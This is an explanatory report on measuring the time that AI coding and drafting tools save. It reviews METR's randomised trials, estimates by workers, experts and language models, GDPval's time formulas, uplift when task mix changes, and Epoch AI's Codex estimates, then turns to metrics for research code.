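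Some evidence fits this account. Dubach cites June 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams. Teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, but the requests were 154% larger and review time was 91% longer. These are associations, and the teams that adopted AI most may have differed in other ways. Larger changes give reviewers more to read, though. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) also found that commits made with agents are larger than those people write alone.

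Output also appears to be held up after the code is written. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, estimates that AI tools together raised the number of commits by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%. MIT Sloan's summary attributes the difference to human bottlenecks at later stages, including review. Agarwal and colleagues found that the median time to merge people's own requests rose from about 5 to 8 hours as agents spread, which is at least consistent with busier reviewers.

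Agents' pull requests have consistently merged faster than people's, and Sarkar found more merges without a significant rise in reverts. Among the Claude users Hua studied, the median time to merge stayed under half an hour with every model. But most of them merged their own pull requests, so they had no separate reviewer to overload. Review is more likely to be a bottleneck in teams that require a colleague's approval. To see whether work has shifted from author to reviewer, a team would have to log the time both spend.

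### Using it to find delays

Time to merge is the right measure when the delay itself matters. Suppose each of 20 users loses 5 minutes a day because of the wrong formula in the documentation. Over the three days that request A waits, they lose 300 minutes, twenty times the human work the request needs.

Time to merge can also show where delays occur, if the team splits the interval using the times of the checks, comments, new commits and merge. For request A, queueing takes up 99% of the interval, so a better draft would save almost no time, while a substitute reviewer could save days. For request B, revising takes 2.5 of the 8 hours, and a better draft might shorten that. When queueing time grows while the number of reviewers stays the same, the team may be drafting faster than it can review.

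The split is approximate. If a reviewer posts a comment two hours after the checks finish, the log does not record how much of that time they spent reading the code.

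## Comparing with work done without AI

Acceptance rate, retained fraction, edit distance, time to fix and time to merge all describe work done with the AI draft. They are not enough to calculate the saving, which also depends on how long the work would have taken without AI (the baseline time).

Teams can randomly choose which tasks people do with AI and which without, then compare the average times. Otherwise, they can ask the worker, an outside expert or a language model to estimate how long a task would take without AI.

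### The early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each in large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. If so, they could choose any tool, or none. Developers recorded their screens, put the finished change through the project's usual review, and reported how long they had worked before and after the review. Because developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not look more productive by splitting a change in two, as they could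 in a study that counts merges.

> change in task time = average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1

With AI allowed, tasks took 19% longer (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but Becker and colleagues adjusted for the AI tasks being slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

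The 19% slowdown is now a historical result because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models. The developers also knew their projects unusually well, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. One developer who was new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as a commit) thought AI had saved three hours on a task involving them.

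### How much of the slowdown was fix-up effort

The trial is still useful because it measured fix-up effort and total task time together. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's generations. All of them said they had to modify AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. In labelled screen recordings from 44 tasks, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning AI output when they could use AI.

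A task that took 100 minutes by hand would have taken 119 with AI, including about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning. Without those 11 minutes it would still have taken 108, so fix-up effort, as measured from the recordings, does not account for the whole slowdown. Developers also spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and making attempts they later threw away. One reported wasting at least an hour using AI on a problem before reverting everything and solving it by hand.

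A team that timed only the repairs would have found 11 minutes of fixing in a two-hour task and could easily have concluded that the tool saved time. Checking the acceptance rate would not have corrected this impression, since Zoominfo's developers accepted an even smaller share of suggestions and also believed they were saving time.

### Why the follow-up is hard to read

METR started a second trial with newer AI tools in August 2025. The results, published in February 2026, cover 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The estimated change in task time with AI was −18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial (95% confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the 47 new ones (−15% to +9%). Both estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero.

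METR considers these numbers an unreliable guide to the real effect, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks by hand. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

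Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI cuts six of them to 90 minutes and the other four to 30, reducing the total time by 34%. If the developer withholds those four from a randomised trial, the trial will show a reduction of only 10%, however carefully the researchers randomise the other six. A trial will also underestimate the reduction if the people who gain most from AI refuse to take part.

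Some of this happened in the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The problem was probably worse in the second trial because the tools had improved and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

People can also drop out after the coin flip. Some developers in the second trial were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it by hand, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the longest tasks, the average time without AI will look too short, and the estimated time saved by AI will be too small.

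Agents that run in the background make work harder to time because developers often do something unrelated while they wait. If a task takes 15 minutes of active time spread over 70 minutes, and would have taken 60 by hand, the developer could report saving 45 minutes or losing 10. Researchers running a trial need to tell developers whether to record active or elapsed time, and developers need to be able to reconstruct that figure afterward.

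The finished work may also differ. Some developers told METR that their code quality, tests or documentation differed when they used AI. Suppose a change takes 60 minutes by hand and 55 with AI, but the AI version includes documentation that would have taken another 20 minutes to write by hand. The recorded saving is 5 minutes, but the saving for the same work is 25. If the AI version had worse code instead, the recorded saving would be too large.

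In the first trial, ten developers had some tasks where AI was allowed and some where it was not. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reports that their changes added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. The extra lines could be useful features and tests, or wordier code. Developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, so larger tasks do not obviously explain the slowdown. A written standard for when a task is finished, along with blind grading, would reduce this uncertainty.

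METR is considering several changes to the design. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments should make people more willing to work without AI. Giving everyone the same task prevents them from withholding the tasks on which AI helps most. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also reduce withholding, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the experiment would need more participants to detect the same effect. METR could also drop the unaided group and compare two models on a fixed task, as it did with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6.

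### The worker's estimate

The easiest way to get a baseline is to ask the people who did the work, who know the task and their own speed, how long it would have taken without AI. But their estimates can be far off. In the first trial, a task that took 100 minutes by hand took 119 with AI, yet developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%. If they remembered the 119 minutes correctly, they must have thought the task would take 149 minutes by hand (119/0.8), about 50% longer than it really would.

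Developers were better at judging which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) reports a similar correlation, 0.67, between developers' estimates and tracked times for 1,000 software tasks from an issue tracker. That correlation uses a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios instead of differences in minutes.

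These results suggest asking workers to forecast how many minutes a task would take without AI before they see a draft, rather than asking afterwards how much the AI helped. The draft then can't influence their answer. The team can also correct the forecasts by having people do a few randomly chosen tasks without AI. If the forecasts for those tasks average 65 minutes and the work takes an average of 50, the forecasts are 30% too high, and the team should multiply the others by 0.77 (50/65). The correction works only if people do the chosen tasks even when they would rather not.

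Surveys ask people for a single estimate covering weeks of work. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked them separately how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more valuable AI had made their work (value).

The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. One version of the value question was how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and another was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire. The gain in speed can exceed the gain in value because people also use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered with. METR (2026) explains in an earlier note that a baseline for the tasks people choose once they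 have AI tends to overstate the gain in value, while a baseline for their old tasks tends to understate it.

Some evidence suggests that even the answers about value are too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had public work available, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others made claims that did not fit METR's sense of what agents can do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in output than in value. METR could not assess the last two.

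METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the first trial, or they may have overreacted to it. Their tasks may also have been different from those of the other groups.

The survey answers may be consistent without being accurate. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The developers in the first trial had similar expectations, forecasting that they would work about 1.3 times as fast (1/0.76) with AI, but they turned out to be slower. The survey may therefore show that this impression is common without showing that it is correct. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so those who did may also be unusual.

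Surveys at AI companies give an even wider range. Anthropic reported that its employees felt 50% more productive with Claude. According to Kwa, a later survey in March 2026 found a median fourfold gain in output, though he advises discounting that result. The models improved between the surveys, but the published figures do not show how much of the increase came from better models and how much from different questions or respondents.

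### An outside expert's estimate

An outside expert with no impression of the tool can estimate how long a task would take without AI. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheet tasks, used human estimates after first trying AI-based ones and finding them too unreliable. People estimated the time as soon as each task was ready, imagining a modeller with about three years' experience who had built similar spreadsheets but might still need to look things up.

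To estimate how long each task would take without AI, experts divided it into reading the instructions, understanding the assumptions, planning the layout, building the model, answering the questions and checking the result. Because building the model usually takes longest, they split it into smaller steps, gave each step a range of times, and added up the midpoints. If one step takes 10 to 20 minutes and another takes 30 to 60, the estimate for both is 60 minutes (15 + 45). This makes it harder to forget part of the task, and a second expert can see which steps they disagree on.

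When an expert estimates how long a task would take without AI, the main risk is imagining the wrong person doing it. People tend to do tasks they are good at, so an expert who imagines a generalist may overestimate the baseline, and a draft that slowed a specialist down may appear to have saved time.

Timing outsiders on the task replaces the expert's guess with a measurement, but the team still has to choose whom to time and how to treat failed attempts. METR does this for its time horizons, which give the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It averages the times of successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026) finds in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between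 people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Suppose two outsiders finish a task in 60 minutes each and a third gives up after 90. Successful attempts took 60 minutes on average, but the three people worked 210 minutes to produce two finished results, or 105 minutes per result. If the team's own staff would sometimes fail too, a 60-minute baseline understates the time a good draft saves.

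### A language model's estimate

A language model can estimate baselines for thousands of tasks at little cost. Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would take with and without AI. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that AI cut the time by about 80%.

These estimates leave out anything people did after closing the chat, including the checking and correcting that the net-saving equation is supposed to count. An 80% cut reduces a 90-minute task to 18 minutes, saving 72. If the user then spends 20 minutes checking and fixing the answer, the saving falls to 52 minutes.

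Anthropic also compared Claude's estimates with tracked times for the 1,000 software tasks. The correlation on the logarithmic scale was 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers' own estimates. The developers knew the projects, while Claude saw only a title and description. Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, so a team that mostly uses AI for short tasks would get a baseline that is too long from Claude's estimates.

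A possible remedy is to include tasks with known times in the prompt as reference points. *BRIDGE* (2026) does this when asking models to predict how long an expert would take, using examples that cover the expected range of difficulty. But Anthropic found little benefit from ten such examples. The logarithmic correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.48, while the rank correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.39.

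Rewording the question changes the estimates little. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that asking about "a human expert" instead of "a skilled human professional" changed two models' predictions by about 3%. In Anthropic's test, estimates from differently worded prompts correlated at 0.89 to 0.93. The estimates are therefore repeatable, but a model can make the same mistake every time.

### Estimating savings from transcripts

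In February 2026, METR published a study that combines a model's estimate of the baseline with a record of when people were working. It uses 5,305 transcripts of sessions with Claude Code, from seven METR technical staff in January 2026. For each person and day, it calculates

> time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

A factor of 4 means that the work took a quarter of the time.

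The method estimates the time spent working with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Suppose someone types at 10:02, 10:07 and 10:31 in one session and at 10:34 in another. If the windows start on the hour, the messages fall into two of them, so the estimate is 20 minutes. A window counts once even if several sessions are active, which avoids the double counting that affected the second trial.

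To estimate the time without AI, one model summarises the agent's actions and keeps the code changes. A second model, the judge, estimates how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful results. Its instructions exclude failed and abandoned work, setting up the agent, and fixing trivial errors that the agent introduced. If the judge estimates 80 minutes for the example above, the factor is 4.

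METR checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members provided 26 of them for their own sessions, and a fifth estimated the other 8 from the resulting pull requests and issues. The judge was typically within a factor of 2 to 3 of the human estimate. If its estimate of 80 minutes should have been 40, the savings factor would be 2 instead of 4. The correlation was 0.83 on the logarithmic scale, so the judge was better at telling long tasks from short ones than at estimating how long they would take. The human estimates are also unverified, because nobody did the work by hand.

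The resulting factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. One person ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once and had a factor of 11.6. The other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 agents and had factors from 2.1 to 6.3. Running several agents may increase the saving, but seven people are too few to show this, and the additional tasks may be less valuable.

The study calls these factors a soft upper bound on the real gain in productivity. One reason is that the judge's baselines are probably too long, since they exceeded the human estimates in most of the 34 checks. They are also based on a general software engineer, while staff often do tasks they specialise in. The judge tends to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining, and it can count the same work twice when someone retries it in a new session. When several staff members estimated their own factors for a few days, every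 estimate was below the judge's.

The transcripts also cover only the work that people chose to do with Claude Code, some of which they would not have done without it. Someone who works with the agent for four hours at a factor of 4 and spends another four hours in meetings does work that would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the factor for the whole day is 2.5 (20/8). The bound is soft because a person could gain more from AI in work that the transcripts do not cover, though METR thinks this is unlikely for these staff.

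Counting only the windows with messages can also leave out fix-up effort. If someone reads a long change for 25 minutes without typing, the method may not count most of that time. In the most extreme session, the user typed two messages and had the agent evaluate 23 software tools. The judge estimated that this would take 785 minutes without AI, and the factor was 196, so the method attributed about 4 minutes (785/196) of human time to the session. If the user then spent another 20 minutes reading the evaluation, the factor would be about 33, which is still a large saving but only a sixth of the original figure. A team that uses this method should time some of its staff directly to see how much reading it leaves out.

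### Choosing a method

A randomised trial is expensive even when people cooperate. In the first METR trial, developers worked for roughly 490 hours, which at $150 an hour comes to about $74,000, and the confidence interval was still 37 percentage points wide. Most teams can't afford this for every new model, so they will rely mainly on estimates and check them with small experiments.

Trials tend to understate the saving from AI when people withhold the tasks on which it helps most, while estimates by workers and language models tend to overstate it. A trial and an estimate for the same group can therefore give a rough range for the saving, though possibly a wide one.

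| Method | Cost | Main bias | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised tasks | High; people have to do many tasks by hand | Saving too small if people refuse or withhold the tasks on which AI helps most | Testing whether a tool saves time at all, and correcting cheaper estimates |
| Worker's estimate | A minute or so per task | Saving usually too large, especially when people judge the AI's effect afterwards | Everyday records, with the unaided time forecast before the draft arrives |
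| Outside expert's estimate | Moderate; an expert has to study each task | Saving too large if the imagined worker is slower than the real one, too small if faster | Fixed sets of tasks on which a team will compare several tools |
| Language model's estimate | Low per task, plus the cost of checking a sample | Baseline often too long, particularly for short tasks | Following trends across thousands of similar tasks |

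## Adding up savings across drafts and tasks

A team can add up the savings once it has a baseline for each task and a record of the human time spent on each draft. The total depends on what people do with every draft, including the ones they throw away.

### Ten tasks of an hour each

Suppose a researcher has ten tasks that would each take 60 minutes by hand, and gets an AI draft for each. Five drafts are nearly right and take 15 minutes of human time each, including prompting and reading. Three have faults the researcher can repair, and take 45 minutes each. The researcher gives up on the other two after 20 minutes each and does those tasks by hand.

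| Drafts | Minutes per task | Total minutes | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nearly right | 15 | 75 | 225 |
| 3 repaired | 45 | 135 | 45 |
| 2 abandoned and redone | 80 (20 + 60) | 160 | −40 |
| **All 10** | | **370** | **230** |

By hand, the ten tasks would have taken 600 minutes, so the drafts saved 230.

If the researcher reviews the three faulty drafts for 10 minutes each, then rejects them and does the work by hand in 60, each of those tasks takes 70 minutes instead of 45. The total rises to 445 minutes and the saving falls to 155. Repairing the drafts therefore saves 75 minutes, about a third of the original saving. This is more than the 45 minutes that the repaired drafts saved compared with working by hand from the start, because rejecting them also wastes 30 minutes of review.

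The acceptance rate is 80% when the researcher repairs the three drafts and 50% when they reject them, but neither percentage is enough to work out the time saved. Multiplying them by the 600-minute baseline gives 480 and 300 minutes, about twice the true savings. If hidden errors had made the three repairs take 130 minutes each, the acceptance rate would still be 80%, but the researcher would have lost 25 minutes overall.

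Averaging the speed-ups is also misleading. The five good drafts made their tasks 4 times as fast, the three repaired ones 1.33 times and the two abandoned ones 0.75 times, for an average of 2.55. But the researcher finished the whole set only 1.62 times as fast (600/370), because the slower tasks take up more of the total time. Averaging percentage savings is similarly misleading when tasks differ in length. If AI cuts a 10-minute task to 2 minutes and a 300-minute task to 270, the average saving is 45%, but the total time falls by only 12%. A team can avoid both problems by adding up the minutes before it calculates any ratio.

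### How OpenAI adds up savings on GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, make a similar calculation for OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. They imagine an expert who asks a model to do the task, reviews the result, and does the whole task unaided if the result falls short. The expected time is

> T = M + R + (1 − w) · H

M is the model's running time, R is the expert's review time and H is the time the expert needs without AI. The win rate, w, is how often expert graders preferred the model's work to a professional's. On average, R is 109 minutes and H is 404 minutes. For GPT-5, w is 39% and M is about 4.5 minutes, so T, the average time per task with AI, is 360 minutes (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404). This saves the expert 44 minutes per task, which makes them 1.12 times as fast as without AI.

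The expert could instead ask the model to try again, up to n times, before taking over. If every try has the same chance of success, the expected time is

> T(n) = (M + R) · (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) / w + (1 − w)ⁿ · H

With unlimited tries, this approaches (M + R)/w, and the speed-ups that Patwardhan and colleagues publish for repeated tries match that limit.

| Model | Win rate | Speed-up counting only the model's time | One try | Repeated tries |
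|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

Another try takes M + R minutes and has a chance w of avoiding H minutes of work, so it saves time on average when w is greater than (M + R)/H, which is about 28% here. GPT-4o's w is well below that, so each extra try makes the expert slower.

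Because the formula gives every try the same chance of success, an expert following it would either never use the model or keep retrying without limit. Patwardhan and colleagues note that the chance probably rises in practice, since the expert can improve the prompt, and that reviewing gets quicker as the expert becomes familiar with the task. But a failure may also mean that the task is too hard for the model. Suppose a model succeeds 78% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half, so its average win rate is 39%. After one failure, the task is probably one of the impossible ones, and another try has only a 14% chance of success, so the expert should stop, even though the formula favors continuing.

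The formula also leaves out repair. It adds 404 minutes for every draft that does not win, as if the expert could use none of it. This matches the case of the researcher who rejects the three repairable drafts. Even a draft that graders rated as good as the professional's version counts as a failure, because w includes only outright wins.

Many of these failures were usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of the GPT-5 drafts that had lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in about 23% the new expert thought the model's version was better after all, which leaves about 48% for "acceptable but subpar". If experts repair a share p of the failures, taking F minutes each after the review, the expected time becomes

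> T = M + R + (1 − w) · [ p · F + (1 − p) · H ]

Suppose experts repaired each of the 48% in an hour and redid the rest. A task would then take 259 minutes on average instead of 360, saving 145 minutes instead of 44. The hour is only an illustration, since Patwardhan and colleagues did not time any repairs.

Other omissions make the model look better than it is. The formula leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes, although about 3% of GPT-5's failures were rated catastrophic. It also leaves out the time spent writing prompts. Experts had written GDPval's prompts in advance, with all the necessary background, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length. The review time could be too high or too low. It comes from graders who were ranking two or more versions, which may take longer than reading one, but they weren't responsible for the work, so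 they may have reviewed it faster.

The speed-ups are also out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that the newer model won or tied on 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. With that figure as w and the same review time, a task would take about 170 minutes (109 + 0.151 × 404), so the expert would work 2.4 times as fast. Review would take 109 of those minutes, so even fixing every failure instantly would save at most another 61. Part of the improvement over GPT-5 comes from counting ties as successes.

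### When to stop repairing

Someone who finds faults in a draft has to decide whether to repair it or start over. Let s be the time already spent on the draft, r the expected time to finish repairing it, and b the expected time to do the task from scratch.

> total time if repairing = s + r
>
> total time if starting over = s + b

Since s appears in both totals, it cannot affect which is smaller. The person should therefore keep repairing as long as r is less than b, the time to start over. Both r and b should include checking and any later correction. Starting over may take less time than the original baseline if the person has learned something from the draft.

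People may keep repairing a draft just to avoid wasting the hour they have already spent on it. They may also give up too soon when they realize that using the draft was a mistake. Suppose a person has spent 20 minutes on a draft for a task that takes 60 minutes from scratch, and expects to need another 50. Finishing the repair would bring the total to 70 minutes, 10 more than if they had never used the draft. Starting over would bring it to 80 minutes, 20 more than if they had never used it.

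The time already spent on a repair can still indicate how much work is left. Suppose 70% of faults take 10 minutes to fix and the rest take 90. The average is 34 minutes, so if doing the task from scratch takes 60 minutes, it makes sense to begin the repair. If the fault is still there after 10 minutes, it will take another 80 to fix, so starting over is faster.

Being able to give up makes some doubtful repairs worth trying. If only 30% of the faults were quick to fix, finishing every repair would take 66 minutes on average, longer than the 60 minutes needed to start over. Trying for 10 minutes and then starting over if necessary would take 52 minutes on average (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 70). The rule should therefore use the expected time for the best available plan, which may include a point at which to give up.

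A draft can fail the finish standard and still be worth repairing. METR roughly estimated that repairing an agent patch it reviewed would have taken, on average, about half as long as developers had spent on the tasks in the study.

The same rule applies to prompting again. An expert who has reviewed three failed GPT-4o drafts of a GDPval task has spent about 330 minutes on them. A fourth try would take another 110 minutes and, with a 12.5% chance of success, save about 50 minutes on average. The expert should do the task by hand, even though the first 330 minutes produced nothing usable.

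### When AI changes which tasks people do

The ten-task example assumes that the researcher would have done the same ten tasks without AI. But people use the time they save to do more, and they tend to choose tasks on which AI helps. In May 2026, METR examined how this affects productivity estimates and distinguished three kinds of uplift (the factor by which AI raises productivity).

| Kind of uplift | Definition |
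|---|---|
| On old tasks | Time without AI divided by time with AI, for the tasks people did before they had AI |
| In value | Value produced with AI divided by value produced without it, in the same working time |
| On new tasks | Time without AI divided by time with AI, for the tasks people choose once they have AI |

Under certain assumptions,

> uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

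In METR's example, an engineer with an eight-hour day and no AI writes four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but does not help with documents. The engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day.

The old tasks would take 8 hours without AI and 6 with it, an uplift of 1.33. The new tasks would take 12 hours without AI and 8 with it, an uplift of 1.5. Uplift in value depends on how much the engineer's employer needs each kind of work. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to 5.66, an uplift of 1.41.

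In the same example, the uplift in value must lie between the other two. With AI, the engineer could have done a third more of everything, or about 5.3 documents and 5.3 pull requests, which would have been worth 1.33 times as much as before. The engineer chose four documents and eight pull requests instead, so that mix must be worth at least as much. Without AI, the engineer could have produced two-thirds of the new mix in eight hours, but chose four of each instead. The old mix must therefore be worth at least two-thirds of the new one, so value cannot have risen to more than 1.5 times what it was.

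The gap widens when AI has a larger effect. In another of METR's examples, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document always takes one hour. The uplift is 1.67 on old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on new tasks. A team that measured only the time saved on its new tasks would conclude its engineers had become three times as productive.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) set out the assumptions and the proof in *Formal Uplift*. They assume that people divide a fixed amount of time among tasks to produce the most value, and that doing twice as much of everything produces twice as much value. People must also judge correctly how much AI helps with each task, which the developers in METR's first trial did not.

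If people misjudge the effect, the order can reverse, so that uplift is higher on the old tasks than on the new ones. Suppose AI cuts a document from 60 minutes to 40 and doesn't speed up pull requests, but the engineer believes the opposite and shifts time to pull requests. The old tasks would take 6 hours 40 minutes with AI instead of eight hours, an uplift of 1.2. The engineer now writes three documents and six pull requests in eight hours, which would have taken nine hours without AI, an uplift of 1.125. METR adds that people may also choose tasks to learn what AI can do, and that there is no standard way to divide work into tasks.

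As expected, the median respondent to METR's survey of technical workers reported a larger gain in speed on current tasks than in value. Counts of output can also overstate the gain in value. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under the engineer's square-root formula, eight times as many pull requests and the same number of documents would be worth 2.8 times as much. Kwa analyzes Anthropic's figure with several economic models and concludes that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. This assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

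Substitution also makes it hard to add up savings across an economy. Anthropic used Claude's estimates of the time saved in conversations to calculate that current models could raise US labour productivity by 1.8% a year for a decade. The calculation uses Hulten's theorem, which multiplies each task's share of costs by the logarithm of its speed-up and sums the results. For the engineer who spends half the day on pull requests and writes them twice as fast, this gives 0.5 × ln 2 = 0.35. That is the logarithm of 1.41, which matches the uplift in value.

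METR objects that Anthropic applies the speed-up to broad categories of work, such as preparing memos and other documents, when people may use Claude mainly for the items in each category that it speeds up most. Suppose someone writes ten one-hour memos a week, and Claude makes two of them five times as fast but cannot help with the others. The ten memos now take 8.4 hours, but applying the fivefold speed-up to the whole category would give an estimate of 2 hours.

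### Cadillac tasks

Uplift on new tasks is most misleading for what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them easy. Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. Building one by hand would have taken months, so AI appears to have saved him that much time. But he had built almost no apps before, even after earlier AI tools made it easier, which suggests that the apps were not worth much to him.

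Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that such tasks may partly explain why workers report being 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

A team can allow for Cadillac tasks by limiting the baseline to what the person would have been willing to spend:

> saving = (baseline time or the most time the person would have spent without AI, whichever is smaller) − human time with AI

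Suppose two of the five nearly perfect drafts in the ten-task example were charts on which the researcher would have spent at most 20 minutes each. With AI they took 15 minutes each, so each is worth 5 minutes instead of 45, and the total saving falls from 230 minutes to 150. This 20-minute limit is hard to measure because people have to say what they would have done. Asking them before the draft arrives should at least keep a good result from influencing the answer.

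When someone does many tasks of the same kind, the number done before and after AI gives a range for the gain. Suppose a chart takes 60 minutes by hand and 10 with AI, and a researcher who used to make 2 a week now makes 10. The gain is at least 100 minutes a week (50 × 2), the time saved on the charts the researcher would have made anyway. It is at most 500 (50 × 10), if all ten charts were worth an hour each. If demand rises steadily as the time per chart falls, the gain is halfway, at 300. For a researcher who used to make none and now makes 10, the range is 0 to 500, so time records alone are of very little use for estimating the gain. This method assumes that the researcher's other uses of time keep the same value per minute.

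### More than a day's work in a day

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has estimated how long the work OpenAI's engineers now finish in a day would take without AI. It studied 41 core contributors to the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026, on 8.2% of the days when they contributed code, they produced work that would have taken an experienced engineer at least 24 hours without AI, up from 2.0% a year earlier.

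Epoch AI's method is similar to the one in METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), but it uses finished code instead of transcripts. Three AI models read each merged pull request and estimated how long one engineer who already knew the project would have taken to write it by hand. Epoch AI took the median of the three estimates and divided those hours evenly among the days when the contributor made commits for the request. It then added up each contributor's hours for each day.

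| Quarter | Days with contributions | At least 12 hours of estimated work | At least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, second (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| 2025, third | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 2025, fourth | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| 2026, first | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| 2026, second (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The 2.0% for early 2025 represents only two days, so it is a poor starting point. The rise since late 2025 is much clearer, from 1.0% to 8.2% in two quarters, but its size depends on how accurate the estimates are. The three models ranked the pull requests by size in much the same order, but for the median request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the true times were twice the estimates, about 25% of days in the latest quarter would have passed the 24-hour mark instead of 8%, and if they were half the estimates, fewer than 8% would have.

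These figures do not give the net saving, because Epoch AI estimated the baseline but did not measure how long the engineers worked or how much of that time they spent reading and repairing AI code. A day's work estimated at 24 hours might have taken 8 hours or 14. The sample also leaves out days without commits, when engineers may have been reviewing code or planning.

Even with accurate working hours, the result would measure uplift on new tasks. Epoch AI calls it an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. Some evidence suggests that the mix of tasks is changing quickly. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who gave it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Some of those tasks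 may be ones people used to do by hand, and others may be Cadillac tasks.

Suppose an engineer spends 8 hours with Codex on a feature that would have taken 24 hours by hand. If the team would have built the feature anyway, using Codex saved 16 hours. If the team would have been willing to spend at most 10 hours on it, the gain is only 2 hours.

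## Applying the measures to research code and experiments

Product software has to keep working for other people, but researchers often write a script to answer one question, run it once and never open it again. They keep the result, such as an accuracy or a difference between two groups, so the script is useful only if that result can be trusted.

Research code also tends to get less checking. *scicode-lint* (2026), a paper on a tool for finding methodological errors in scientific Python code, notes that most research code comes from scientists who rarely have access to expert code review. The most dangerous bugs in research code produce plausible but wrong results. There may be no test to catch them, because a test needs a known answer and the researcher is running the experiment to find that answer. For example, simulation code can run without raising an error and still solve the wrong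 equations, according to work cited in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026).

### Acceptance, retention and merging without a product

Acceptance rate is a poor measure of a draft's value when the draft is a one-off script. Running the script is usually the quickest way to find out what it does, so a researcher will accept nearly any draft that looks harmless.

The fraction of code retained depends on how tidy the researcher is. A researcher who saves a figure but deletes the 80-line script behind it has retained 0% of the code, while one who saves the whole notebook, including failed attempts, has retained 100%, even though the drafts may have been equally useful. It is better to count results. If a draft produces six numbers and four are still in the final analysis after checking, the retained fraction is 67%. Both measures rise when people check less carefully.

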